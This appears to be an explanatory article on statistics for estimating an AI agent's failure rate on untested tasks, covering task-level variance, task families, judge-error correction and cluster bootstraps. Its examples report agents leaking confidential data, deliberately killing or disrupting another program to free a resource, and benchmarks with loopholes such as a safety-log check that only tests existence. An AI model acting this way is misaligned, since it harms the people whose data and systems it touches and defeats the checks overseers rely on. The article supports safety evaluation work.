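# Estimating an AI agent's failure rate on tasks outside the evaluation suite

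## Why a suite's average failure rate does not give the risk on a new task

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as email, a browser or a database, that works through a job in many steps. Before a company or a regulator relies on an agent, evaluators usually try it on a limited set of test jobs and count how often it does something unsafe. The people who use the result mostly care about jobs that nobody has tested. Estimating the failure rate on those jobs is a problem of statistical inference, and the average failure rate from the test can be a badly wrong estimate.

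A joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, published in June 2026, is a good example. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 scenarios, six from each institute, in which an agent could leak sensitive data during ordinary office work without an attacker. In one, a customer asks about a late laptop delivery and pushes for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent is not allowed to reveal. In another, the agent writes public help pages from internal support tickets. Three unnamed models, labelled A, B and C, attempted every scenario ten times. Each institute built its own testing pipeline and ran the whole exercise separately, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and graded the transcripts against a checklist for each scenario. A run counted as fully safe only if it met every safety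 item that applied.

In Singapore's pipeline, Model B was fully safe in 60 of 60 runs on the six Singaporean scenarios and 33 of 55 on the six Korean ones. (The institutes excluded another five runs that hit the step limit.) So with the same pipeline and grader, the same model failed in 0% of runs on one half of the test and 40% on the other. Korea's pipeline produced nearly the same split, with 59 of 60 runs fully safe on the Singaporean scenarios and 27 of 51 on the Korean ones.

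Someone who had only the first six scenarios, and treated their 60 clean runs as independent, would have concluded with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 5%. Pooling all 12 scenarios gives 22 failures in 115 runs, or 19%, which is also misleading because the rate was 0% in the first six scenarios and 40% in the other six.

### Tasks, runs and two stages of chance

A *task* is one scenario with its instructions, environment and scoring rule. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task, and a *failure* is a run that breaks the safety criterion the evaluators fixed in advance. The *suite* is the set of tasks they tested. The *task population* is all the tasks the estimate should cover, weighted by how often each comes up in use.

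Chance affects a suite's average failure rate in two ways. First, another team, or the same team in another month, would have picked different tasks. Second, runs on the same task can end differently, because language models generate their output partly at random (as did the simulated user in the joint test). One can think of each task as having its own *task failure rate*, the long-run share of runs on it that end in failure. Drawing a task then also draws a failure rate, and each run on that task fails with that probability.

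Repeating the same scenarios reduces only the uncertainty caused by randomness between runs. Ten thousand runs on the six Singaporean scenarios would have measured Model B's failure rate on those six very precisely, but provided no information about the six Korean scenarios. The calculation that gave "below about 5%" counted 60 observations, but the suite provided a sample of only six for estimating the risk on new tasks.

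How much this matters depends on how much failure rates differ between tasks. Six tasks would be as informative as sixty if the rates hardly differed, but it would be rash to assume that of current AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls capabilities "jagged", meaning that leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. In the joint test, failure rates differed widely even among one institute's scenarios. In Korea's runs, Model B was fully safe at most one time in ten on each of two Korean scenarios, one where the agent files security issues and one where it moves configuration files into a public repository. Across the other four, roughly four runs in five were safe.

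### Which risk a decision depends on

"The agent's failure rate" can mean at least three things: the average rate over the task population, the rate on one new task, or the chance of at least one failure during a deployment. People easily confuse these, and a suite's average most directly estimates the population average.

The average is the right number for some decisions. An operator who sends an agent a huge variety of requests may care about little else. If 2% of runs across the population fail, then about 2,000 of 100,000 varied requests will fail. When the operator is deciding how many staff to hire to deal with those failures, it hardly matters whether they are spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of request. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, acknowledge the same point for medicine, where the average efficacy of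 a treatment may be what health care providers most need to know.

A firm that wants the agent for one particular job, such as processing refunds all day, is in a different position. It in effect draws one task from the population and faces that task's failure rate every time it uses the agent. The firm can use the average to estimate the middle of the possible rates, but not how far its own task's rate might be from that middle. For Model B, the distance could evidently be large.

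The chance of at least one failure matters when even a single failure is unacceptable, for instance if the agent could publish a production password. This chance depends on the length of the deployment as well as the failure rates, and short tests predict it poorly. If an agent succeeds on a task 98% of the time, ten runs will all succeed about 82% of the time, but sixty runs will all succeed only about 30% of the time. An evaluator who sees ten successes and assumes the failure rate is zero will predict with certainty that sixty runs will all succeed.

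*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) measures this kind of error. With ten runs per task, estimates of the chance of 60 successes in 60 trials were off by about 12 percentage points on average when calculated directly from the observed success rates. First estimating how success rates were distributed across tasks cut the error to about 5 points. The spread between tasks is therefore useful even to someone who only wants to know whether the agent will ever fail.

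Finite testing generally can't show that an agent will fail on no task in the population, which is a much stricter requirement. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove impossibility results for evaluators who can only send a model inputs and look at the answers. This is because a model's errors can all fall on a small set of tasks that nobody tried. Random sampling of tasks gives guarantees about averages without any assumptions about the model's internals, but a guarantee about every task would need such assumptions.

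### Two suites that both average 10%

Two hypothetical agents can have the same average failure rate but different risks on a particular task. In the even case, the agent has a 10% chance of failing each task. In the lumpy case, the agent always fails one task in ten and never fails the rest. A large enough suite would give both agents the same score. The figures below assume that tasks are drawn at random from a large population.

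| | Even case | Lumpy case |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rate on one new task | 10% | 0% (nine chances in ten) or 100% (one in ten) |
| Chance of any failure in 20 runs of one new task | 88% | 10% |
| Chance of any failure in one run on each of 20 new tasks | 88% | 88% |
| Chance of seeing no failure in a suite of 10 tasks with 10 runs each | about 1 in 38,000 | 35% |

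The bottom row is worrying for safety testing because, in the lumpy case, more than a third of evaluation teams would see no failures in 100 runs and report a perfect record for an agent that always fails a tenth of its tasks.

An operator who means to repeat one task many times is better off with the lumpy agent, though, because it has a 90% chance of never failing that task. If every run is a new task, the two agents carry the same risk. The operator can also check the lumpy agent with a single trial run before relying on it for a new task. If that run succeeds, every later run of the task will too, whereas the even agent would still have a 10% chance of failing the next run.

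Real agents presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, but tasks very like the always-failing one do occur. In Singapore's runs of the late-laptop scenario, for which Baek and colleagues had made the simulated customer pushy, Models A and C each did the job correctly in all ten runs. None of those runs was fully safe, because both models disclosed information they should have withheld every time.

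Ordinary question-answering benchmarks show a milder version of this contrast. *New Report*, a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its work on evaluation statistics, compares two sets of questions on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One set is about small tables of data, and the other is about whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logic questions, the table questions gave more consistent results across repeated attempts at the same question, and more of the variation lay between questions. The table set is therefore closer to the lumpy case and the logic set closer to the even one, even though their averages are about the same.

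### Log-odds, exchangeability and two kinds of interval

Estimating the risk on a new task requires describing how failure rates vary over the population, and percentages are an awkward scale for this. Suppose rates average 10% and typically deviate from that by 15 points. A bell curve would then put a good share of tasks below 0%, which is impossible. Statisticians therefore often work with *log-odds*. The odds of failure are the ratio of failures to non-failures, so a rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds have no minimum or maximum. A step from 1% to 2% is about as long on this scale as a step from 33% to 50%, since each roughly doubles the odds. But a task that truly never fails, or always fails, has infinite log-odds, negative or positive. To place the lumpy agent above on the scale, an analyst would have to read "always" as "very nearly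 always".

Evaluators usually justify predicting an agent's failure rate on an untested task from its results on tested ones by judging the tasks to be *exchangeable*. This means that, before seeing results, they know nothing that marks any task, tested or new, as likelier to fail, and could shuffle the labels on the tasks without changing what they expect. The failure rates can still differ from task to task.

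There is a decent case that the Singaporean and Korean scenarios were not exchangeable. Different institutes developed them, and four of the six Korean scenarios have the agent put something in a public place (issues and a report, a code repository, a blog post, help pages), while the Singaporean ones mostly end in messages to particular people. A careful reader might have guessed beforehand that the public ones were riskier, but this is partly hindsight. In the same Singapore runs, Model A was fully safe 52% of the time on the Singaporean scenarios and 46% on the Korean ones, a small gap. An evaluator who had looked at Model A first would have had little reason to separate the two groups, and would then have been surprised by Model B's results.

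This way of thinking comes largely from meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies, above all clinical trials. Trials of one treatment differ in their patients, doses and outcome measures, so their true effects differ too, much as failure rates differ between tasks. Higgins and colleagues point out that researchers design each trial in light of earlier results rather than drawing it at random from a pool of possible trials. They argue that the analysis can instead assume exchangeability, which is a judgement of similarity and doesn't require random sampling. If a known feature does matter, researchers can still treat the studies as exchangeable after adjusting for it. Analyses of task suites need the same assumption, because people write tasks on purpose and rarely sample them.

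Meta-analysis also shows most clearly why the difference between a confidence interval and a prediction interval matters. As used here, a *confidence interval* is a range for the average failure rate over the task population, and a *prediction interval* is a range for the failure rate of one new task from that population. Testing more tasks narrows the confidence interval, in principle to zero, but the prediction interval stops narrowing once it reaches the real spread between tasks. After testing the lumpy agent on a thousand tasks, an evaluator would know its 10% average failure rate to within about two percentage points, but would still know only that the agent will probably succeed on the next task and might fail it every time.

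Higgins and colleagues took eight real trials of human albumin, a treatment for critically ill patients, which showed no detectable differences in effect beyond chance. They then constructed 80 artificial studies whose results varied widely but had the same average effect and standard error as the real trials. A reader given only the average and its confidence interval could not tell the two sets apart, though a doctor would want to act quite differently on them.

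The confidence interval is often wider than people expect when it accounts for the choice of tasks. In a comparison of 20 models, with 30 tasks and five runs per task, *Few Trials, Many Metrics* reports 95% intervals 25 to 30 percentage points wide.

Psychologists had the same problem earlier, with words instead of tasks. Edmund Coleman complained in 1964 that many studies of verbal behaviour had little scientific point if their conclusions held only for the words in the experiment. Herbert H. Clark named the mistake in 1973, in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A researcher shows people a few nouns and a few verbs, finds a difference, and draws a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, although the statistical analysis treats those few words as the only ones of interest. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) found the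 problem still widespread in brain imaging. Of 100 sampled experiments, 63 used several stimuli and clearly called for generalizing beyond them, and the researchers knew of no primary study in the field that had modelled both participants and stimuli as samples.

In their simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, a correct analysis reduced the apparent strength of an effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants while keeping the stimuli few made the overstatement worse. In the same way, adding runs on the same few tasks makes an agent's failure rate look like a more reliable estimate for new tasks than it is.

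Official guidance on AI evaluation now includes this distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the NIST summary, separates "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of questions, and some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Both measures are averages, so the firm with one refund process to automate would also need a prediction interval.

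## Deciding which tasks, runs and failures the estimate covers

A prediction interval gives a range for a new task from the same population as the tested ones. It is useful only if evaluators have defined that population, which tasks count as separate, and which runs count as failures. Each of these choices can move the result by tens of percentage points, so evaluators should write them down before looking at any data, or they will be tempted to pick whichever version gives the nicer number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, also tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and leaving out before they run anything.

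### The task population

Software engineers use an *operational profile* to list what people do with a system and how often they do each thing. In Musa's (1999) example of a telephone service, the operations included answered voice calls without a pager (18%), unanswered ones (17%) and faxes (15%). If testers draw their tests in those proportions, the share of tests that fail estimates the share of uses that will fail. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It defines reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks, drawn from the profile, without a failure.

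When a suite's mix of tasks differs from the profile's, evaluators can reweight it. They sort the tasks into types, multiply each type's failure rate by its share of real use, and add up the results. In an invented data set of 12 tasks with 10 runs each, the agent failed 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 9 times. That is 24 failures in 120 runs, or 20%. If the tasks with 5 and 9 failures are the only two in which the agent publishes something, the failure rate is 70% for publishing tasks and 10% for the other ten.

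| Publishing tasks as a share of real use | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11% |
| 17%, as in the invented suite | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |

The agent and its runs are the same in every row. The 40% is less reliable than the 20%, though, because most of it comes from just two tasks.

A real model's accuracy also depends on the mix of questions users send it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Users who sent it nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and users with the opposite mix about 59%.

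The natural source for a profile is a log of user requests, but logs are often short, and there may be none before deployment. If 10 of 50 logged requests in the invented example involve publishing, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. The average failure rate could then be between 17% and 30%, even if the failure rate for each task type is exactly right.

Evaluators without a log have to assume a profile and say that they did. For example, in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) assessed software that reads the official hazard statements for chemicals off a web page. They assumed that 20% of requests would concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% substances with several. Task types are also usable only if they depend on something visible in the request. The researchers point out that theirs don't, because the hazard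 statements are the answer the software is supposed to find, so nobody could sort incoming requests by how many there are.

### Which tasks count as separate

Suites often contain many versions of one task. Varying the wording is worthwhile because it can change the results a lot. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt format moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. But ten paraphrases of a refund request still measure only the refund task and give no information about booking flights. The evaluator should count them as runs of one task, ideally with each wording appearing about as often as users produce it.

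Paired variants of a task also shouldn't be counted as separate tasks. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent will shut down or damage somebody else's running program to free up a resource it needs. It has 268 tasks, each run under three sets of instructions, one of which asks the agent to leave existing programs alone. Counting these as 804 tasks would be wrong.

Tasks from one template are a harder case because they differ from each other, but less than their number suggests. *SCOPER* (2026), a test of simulated household robots, has 870 tasks, and the basic ones come from 35 templates. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered records, all the tasks about discussion threads draw on the same three parent issues, and the paper states that the tasks are not independent samples.

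A workable rule is to link any two tasks that share a template, source material or environment, and to treat all tasks connected by these links, even indirectly, as one *task family*. A suite can have far fewer families than tasks. *2d-fet-bench* (2026), a benchmark on designing transistors, has 128 tasks. Grouping them by specification gives 104 groups, and grouping them by source image gives 82. Linking tasks that share either one gives 61 groups, the largest with 31 tasks.

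Taken literally, the rule can group too many tasks together. If one person wrote a whole suite around one simulated office, the entire suite would be a single family. When a link between two tasks is doubtful, evaluators can ask whether learning that the agent failed one would change their guess about the other more than their guess about the rest of the suite. The difference between Model B's results on the two halves of the Singapore–Korea test gives some support for linking by author, even though that would leave the test with only two families. If the right grouping is still unclear, evaluators can run the analysis under each one and report both results.

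Tunctürk and colleagues show how much the choice of unit can matter. They ran each model ten times on each of nine substances, and GPT-5-mini had no failures. When they treated every run as independent, their estimates of its failure rate ranged from 0.05% to 3.6%, depending on their starting assumptions. When they counted each substance once, the estimates ranged from 0.4% to 34%.

Families also need weights. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares three weighting schemes for data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and treats choosing between them as choosing which tasks to average over. Suppose three families have 16, 4 and 1 tasks, with failure rates of 50%, 10% and 0%. The average failure rate is 40% if every task has equal weight and 20% if every family does. METR's compromise, which weights each family by the square root of its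 size, gives 31%. None of these schemes is correct in general. The size of a family usually reflects how easy it was to write more tasks of that kind, so the operational profile should set the weights if it is known.

The written plan should also specify whether the "new task" will come from a family already in the suite or from a new one. Failure is much easier to predict on a seventeenth task in the family of 16 than on a task unlike anything tested. An estimate for new families should treat each family as one sampled unit. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) therefore resamples whole families to compute its intervals from METR's data.

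### What counts as a failure

A safety checklist usually has several criteria, and evaluators can report either the share of criteria the agent met or the share of runs in which it met all of them. The two shares can be very different. In Korea's runs of the Korean scenarios, Baek and colleagues found that Model C met 227 of the 283 safety criteria that applied, or 80%, but met all of them in only 19 of 50 runs, or 38%. For Model B in Singapore's runs of the same scenarios, the two figures were 93% and 60%.

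Most of the gap arises because a run has to meet several criteria at once. Model C's runs had between five and six applicable criteria on average, and an agent that independently met each one 80% of the time would meet them all in about 29% of runs. The actual rate of 38% is a bit higher, presumably because violations tend to occur together.

For most safety decisions, the all-criteria rate is the relevant one, because meeting the other four criteria doesn't make up for leaking a customer's data. But a longer checklist gives the agent more ways to fail, so one task can look riskier than another just because its author was more thorough. Setting a severity threshold helps with this. Zhao's hypothetical standard for a customer-support system counts only failures of "severity 3 or higher", such as disclosing private account information, and requires 95% confidence that fewer than 2.5% of billing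 conversations contain one.

Agents that never reach the risky step cause a different problem. An agent that fails to send an email can't leak a secret in it, but it also hasn't shown that it would have kept the secret. Baek and colleagues marked such criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the safety figures. For Model C in the example above, this removed 67 of 350 criteria. No safety criterion applied in ten of the 60 runs, which left 50.

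Of those 50 runs, 31 broke at least one criterion, a failure rate of 62%. Counting the other ten runs as safe would lower the rate to 52%. The lower rate describes how often this version of the agent would mishandle data per attempt, but it includes ten runs that were safe only because the agent wasn't competent enough to reach a risky step. A more capable version would presumably reach one more often. It is better to calculate the failure rate from the runs that reached a risky step and to report the share of runs that didn't alongside it. Even 62% may be too low, because a run still counts as fully safe if the agent handled one risky step well and never reached the others.

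Two sensible definitions of failure can also give different rates for the same behaviour. In the default condition of CLASHBench, agents deliberately interfered with the other program in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 44.5% when Xie and colleagues counted runs in which the agent completed its own task and the other program failed its health check. The second definition excludes runs in which the agent kills the other program and then fails its own task. For conflicts over a name or a network port, the two rates were 84% and 49%.

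### Model version, scaffold and tools

A failure rate applies to a whole system, which includes the model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the *scaffold*, the software that passes instructions to the model and carries out its actions. The Stanford AIMS Lab accordingly treats a combination of model and scaffold as what an agent benchmark tests.

Xie and colleagues ran the same models on the same cases through two scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode. The decision to interfere differed in 17.9% of the matched pairs, although the average rates were only 1.5 percentage points apart. Some of the disagreement must be chance, since most cases had a single run per condition. Still, switching scaffolds might make an individual task, such as a firm's refund process, go from safe to unsafe while barely changing the average.

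The plan should therefore record the exact model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and step limit, and whether the agent's memory is cleared between runs. The version is easy to get wrong. Tunctürk and colleagues note that they called two of their models by general names rather than dated versions, so a later team might unknowingly test different versions.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

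Evaluators often have a language model, known as a *judge*, read each transcript and decide whether the agent failed. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of clean runs it correctly passes. The rate it reports mixes real failures with false alarms:

judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

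true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human labels on whether pairs of comments about a scientific paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1%) and rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8%). Suppose a safety judge is this accurate and flags 6 of 120 runs, or 5%. The corrected rate is (0.050 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 2%, so more than half of the flags would be false alarms. This judge would flag about 4 runs in 120 even for an agent that never failed. At a judged rate of 20%, false alarms and missed failures cancel out, so the correction would leave the average in the invented data set unchanged.

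The correction is uncertain. If GPT-5.4 had made one false alarm in 94 instead of three, which would not have been surprising, the corrected rate would be 4.6%. With six, it would be below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator gets close to zero.

A judge that misses failures is more dangerous than one that raises false alarms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge, used on agents that handle transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If a judge catches a fifth of failures and never raises a false alarm, an agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 30% chance of completing 120 independent runs without being flagged. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a judged failure rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate unless humans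 have checked some of the transcripts.

Such checks should look at whole runs. In Singapore's runs, the human reviewers and the judge agreed on 405 of 408 criteria but on only 91.7% of runs, because one disputed criterion can change the verdict on a run. Agreement in Korea's runs was 98.5% for Model A and 91.9% for Model B, so a correction derived from one model may not suit another. The International Network's guidance recommends a representative sample for human checks. Such a sample is good for measuring false alarms, but if the agent fails 1% of the time, a sample of 36 runs will probably contain no failures, leaving reviewers unable to measure sensitivity. They may have to add transcripts with known failures.

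Judge error also makes tasks look more alike than they are. With the sensitivity and specificity above, a task on which the agent never fails would get a judged failure rate of about 3% on average, and one on which it always fails would get 87%.

### Are benchmark tasks a sample of anything?

The tasks in an evaluation suite are usually not drawn from a list of real jobs, so the suite may not represent any wider set of tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27% used convenience sampling (taking whatever items were at hand) and only 17% used random or stratified sampling. Safety suites have the further problem that people often write the tasks to provoke failure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), for instance, consists of 40 scenarios that put the agent under strong pressure to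 hit a target. Some include deliberate loopholes, such as a script that checks whether a safety log exists but not whether it is genuine.

Zhao makes a related distinction between tests that look for faults and tests that estimate how often people will run into them. In a classic study of IBM software, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A suite full of traps could similarly consist mostly of situations that rarely arise. Evaluators can correct for this by reweighting if they know how heavily they oversampled the traps, but it is hard to see how anyone could find that out for the 40 scenarios.

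These suites lack the guarantees of random sampling, but an estimate for new tasks can rest on exchangeability instead, as in meta-analysis, provided that somebody argues for it. For an agent, the argument is roughly that someone who knew the operator's business but had not seen any results could not say whether the suite's tasks or the operator's own jobs were more likely to go wrong. The argument should cover where the task ideas came from and which tasks the evaluators threw out. Dropping tasks because of how agents did on them is especially damaging, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* lists it among the things that can bias estimates from repeated runs. The burden of proof is on whoever wants to generalise. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026), which is mainly about AI systems that make claims about people,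 says that an institution must justify any extension beyond the population it observed.

If the argument fails, the result still describes tasks like those in the suite. Xie and colleagues present CLASHBench as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen. Their 44.5% rate applies, at best, to new cases in which another program already holds what the agent needs. An operator who knew from other evidence that one job in 200 involves such a conflict could estimate that about 0.2% of jobs would end in such an incident.

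An agent may fail more often in ordinary use than on a deliberately hard suite. The suite's failure rate might be an upper limit for the kinds of failure its designers had in mind, but they can easily miss others. Model B had a clean record on the Singaporean scenarios, which were full of secrets to leak, but it still failed on the Korean ones.

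## Measuring how much failure rates differ between tasks

After choosing the tasks and defining failure, evaluators can count the failures on each task and compare the rates. The observed rates usually vary more between tasks than the true rates do, because with only a handful of runs per task, chance raises some observed rates and lowers others.

If an agent had exactly a 20% chance of failing every task, an evaluator who ran each of 12 tasks ten times would typically see one task with no failures and a few with three or four. The observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points by chance alone. In the invented data set, the agent also fails 20% of the time on average, but four tasks have no failures and one has nine. A task with a true failure rate of 20% would fail nine or more times in ten runs only about four times in a million, so the true rates must differ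 between tasks.

### Subtracting the within-task part

The two sources of spread add up, provided that the evaluator works with variances (squared standard deviations):

variance of observed rates = between-task variance + within-task part

The *between-task variance* is the variance of the true task failure rates. Observed failure rates have additional within-task variance because each task has only a few runs. An evaluator can calculate the variance of the observed rates, estimate the within-task variance from the runs, and subtract it to estimate the between-task variance.

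For the invented data, the ingredients are as follows. A task's observed rate is p, and its within-task part is p(1 − p) divided by the number of runs minus one, here 9. (Dividing by 10 would slightly underestimate it, because p comes from the same ten runs.)

| Failures in 10 runs | Number of tasks | Squared distance of p from 0.20 | p(1 − p)/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.0100 |
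| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.0178 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0233 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0278 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.0100 |

The squared distances for all 12 tasks add up to 0.78, and dividing by 11 gives a variance of observed rates of 0.0709. Subtracting the average of the last column, 0.0106, leaves a between-task variance of 0.0604 (calculated from unrounded values). Its square root is a standard deviation of 0.25. The true rates typically lie about 25 percentage points from an average of only 20%, so the distribution must be very lopsided, with many tasks near zero and a few far above the average.

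This estimate depends heavily on one task. The task with nine failures contributes 0.49 of the 0.78 sum of squared deviations. Without it, the average failure rate would be 14% and the between-task standard deviation would be about 12 points, half the estimate for all 12 tasks. Twelve tasks can be enough to show that failure rates differ, but they are too few to measure precisely how much.

The subtraction can also give a negative number when the observed rates are closer together than chance alone would usually put them. Analysts then set the between-task variance to zero. An estimate of zero doesn't prove that the tasks are equally risky, and with few tasks and few runs it is weak evidence that they are even similar.

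The method needs at least two runs on each task. With one run, every observed failure rate is 0% or 100%, so a task that always fails looks the same as one that failed by bad luck. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, had this problem when testing six versions of a coding agent once each on 70 programming tasks. All six versions solved 25 of the tasks, all six failed 20, and the results on the other 25 were mixed. For those 25, one run per task wasn't enough to tell whether the versions really differed or had been lucky on different tasks.

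### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

A between-task variance of 0.0604 is hard to judge on its own. The *intraclass correlation* turns it into a share, by dividing it by the total variance of run outcomes. When a run either fails or doesn't, the total variance is the average failure rate times one minus that rate, so here it is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, and the intraclass correlation is 0.0604/0.16, or 0.38. (Estimating the total by adding up the two variance components separately gives 0.36. With this little data the difference doesn't matter.)

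The intraclass correlation is 0 for the even agent from the first section and 1 for the lumpy agent, which always fails some tasks and never fails the rest. It is also the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same task. In the invented data, an agent that has failed a new task once has about a 50% chance of failing it again on the next run, compared with a 20% chance of failing a different new task.

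This correlation determines how much information repeated runs add. If k tasks have n runs each, B is the between-task variance and W is the variance of a single run around its own task's rate, then, as Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write it, the average over all runs has variance

B/k + W/(kn)

If all kn runs were independent, the variance would be (B + W)/(kn). Dividing the true variance by this one gives (nB + W)/(B + W), which simplifies to

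design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × intraclass correlation

The *design effect* is the factor by which an analysis understates the variance of the average when it ignores which task each run came from. For the invented data it is 1 + 9 × 0.38, or about 4.4, so the 120 runs give about as much information about the population average as 27 independent runs.

In the invented example, more runs on the same tasks would make the average only slightly more precise. About 85% of its variance comes from B/k, which shrinks only when tasks are added. Even unlimited runs on these 12 tasks would reduce the standard error only from 7.7 percentage points to 7.1.

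### Confidence intervals with tasks as the unit

Treating all 120 runs as independent gives the hypothetical average failure rate a standard error of √(0.16/120), or 3.7 percentage points, and a naive 95% confidence interval of 13% to 27%.

Treating the 12 observed task rates as the data gives a better interval. Their standard deviation is 0.27, and dividing by √12 gives a standard error of 7.7 points. With only 12 tasks, the multiplier should be 2.20 instead of the usual 1.96, because the standard deviation is an estimate. The interval then runs from 3% to 37%, more than twice as wide as the naive one. This calculation doesn't require separating the two kinds of chance, because the observed rates already reflect both. But it assumes that averages of 12 tasks roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for rates as skewed as these.

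The naive calculation still appears in advice on evaluating agents. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error that divides by the total number of runs, although the variance formula they give later in the paper contradicts it. They ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of 86 medium-difficulty questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and it answered 54.2% correctly. The recommended formula would give a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. The interval they report, 44.9% to 63.5%, is seven times as wide as that formula implies, and it matches a calculation that treats questions, not runs, as the unit.

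Evaluators often use a *cluster bootstrap* instead, which makes no assumption about a bell curve. Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, describe a simple version for an agent benchmark with five runs per task:

1. Calculate the failure rate of each task over its runs.
2. Draw tasks at random from the suite until there are as many as in the original, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
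3. Average the rates of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The second step draws whole tasks because drawing individual runs would treat the runs as independent and give the naive interval again. If tasks come in families, the evaluator should draw whole families for the same reason.

On the invented data, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of about 8% to 36%. The interval is rightly lopsided, because most tasks have low failure rates and the few with high rates can raise the average a lot. But it is somewhat too narrow, because the bootstrap doesn't account for how poorly 12 tasks measure the spread and can only resample tasks already in the suite. If the population includes a kind of task that the agent always fails and the suite lacks, resampling can't add it. Nguyen, who simulated a significance test based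 on a related bootstrap on the actual task sets before relying on it, warns that few or very unequal clusters can also distort the error rates of such tests.

The bootstrap doesn't work when an agent has no failures. Every resampled average is then zero, so both ends of the interval are zero too, however few tasks the suite has.

### Tau and I-squared

Meta-analysts describe the same spread with two other statistics. The first, *tau*, is the standard deviation of the true rates expressed as log-odds, and tau squared is the between-task variance. The odds of failure on a task one tau above the middle are e^tau times the odds on the middle task, where e is about 2.7. If the middle task fails 10% of the time and tau is 1, a task one tau above it fails 23% of the time and a task one tau below it fails 4% of the time. If tau is 2, those rates are 45% and 1.5%.

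Calculating tau directly from failure counts is awkward because a task with no failures has log-odds of minus infinity. A common correction is to add half a failure and half a non-failure to every task. With this correction, the DerSimonian-Laird method, which is standard in meta-analysis, gives a tau of about 1.0 for the invented data, which is probably too low. If the average rate is 20%, a tau of 1.0 implies that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, while the direct subtraction gave 25. The correction moves the estimated rates of the four tasks without failures towards 50%, and the method then gives those tasks little weight. Models fitted to the counts themselves, such as the beta-binomial, don't need the correction.

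The other statistic, *I-squared*, is probably the most widely reported measure of such differences in medicine. Higgins and Thompson introduced it in 2002. It is the share of the variance of the *observed* rates that reflects real differences. To calculate it, an analyst squares each observed result's distance from the weighted average, divides by that result's sampling variance, and adds these up. The total, Q, should be about k − 1 for k studies or tasks if there are no real differences. I-squared is (Q − (k − 1))/Q, or zero if that is negative. When every task has the same number of runs and the analyst uses a common within-task variance, I-squared equals the between-task variance divided by the variance of the observed rates. For the invented data it is 0.0604/0.0709, or 85%.

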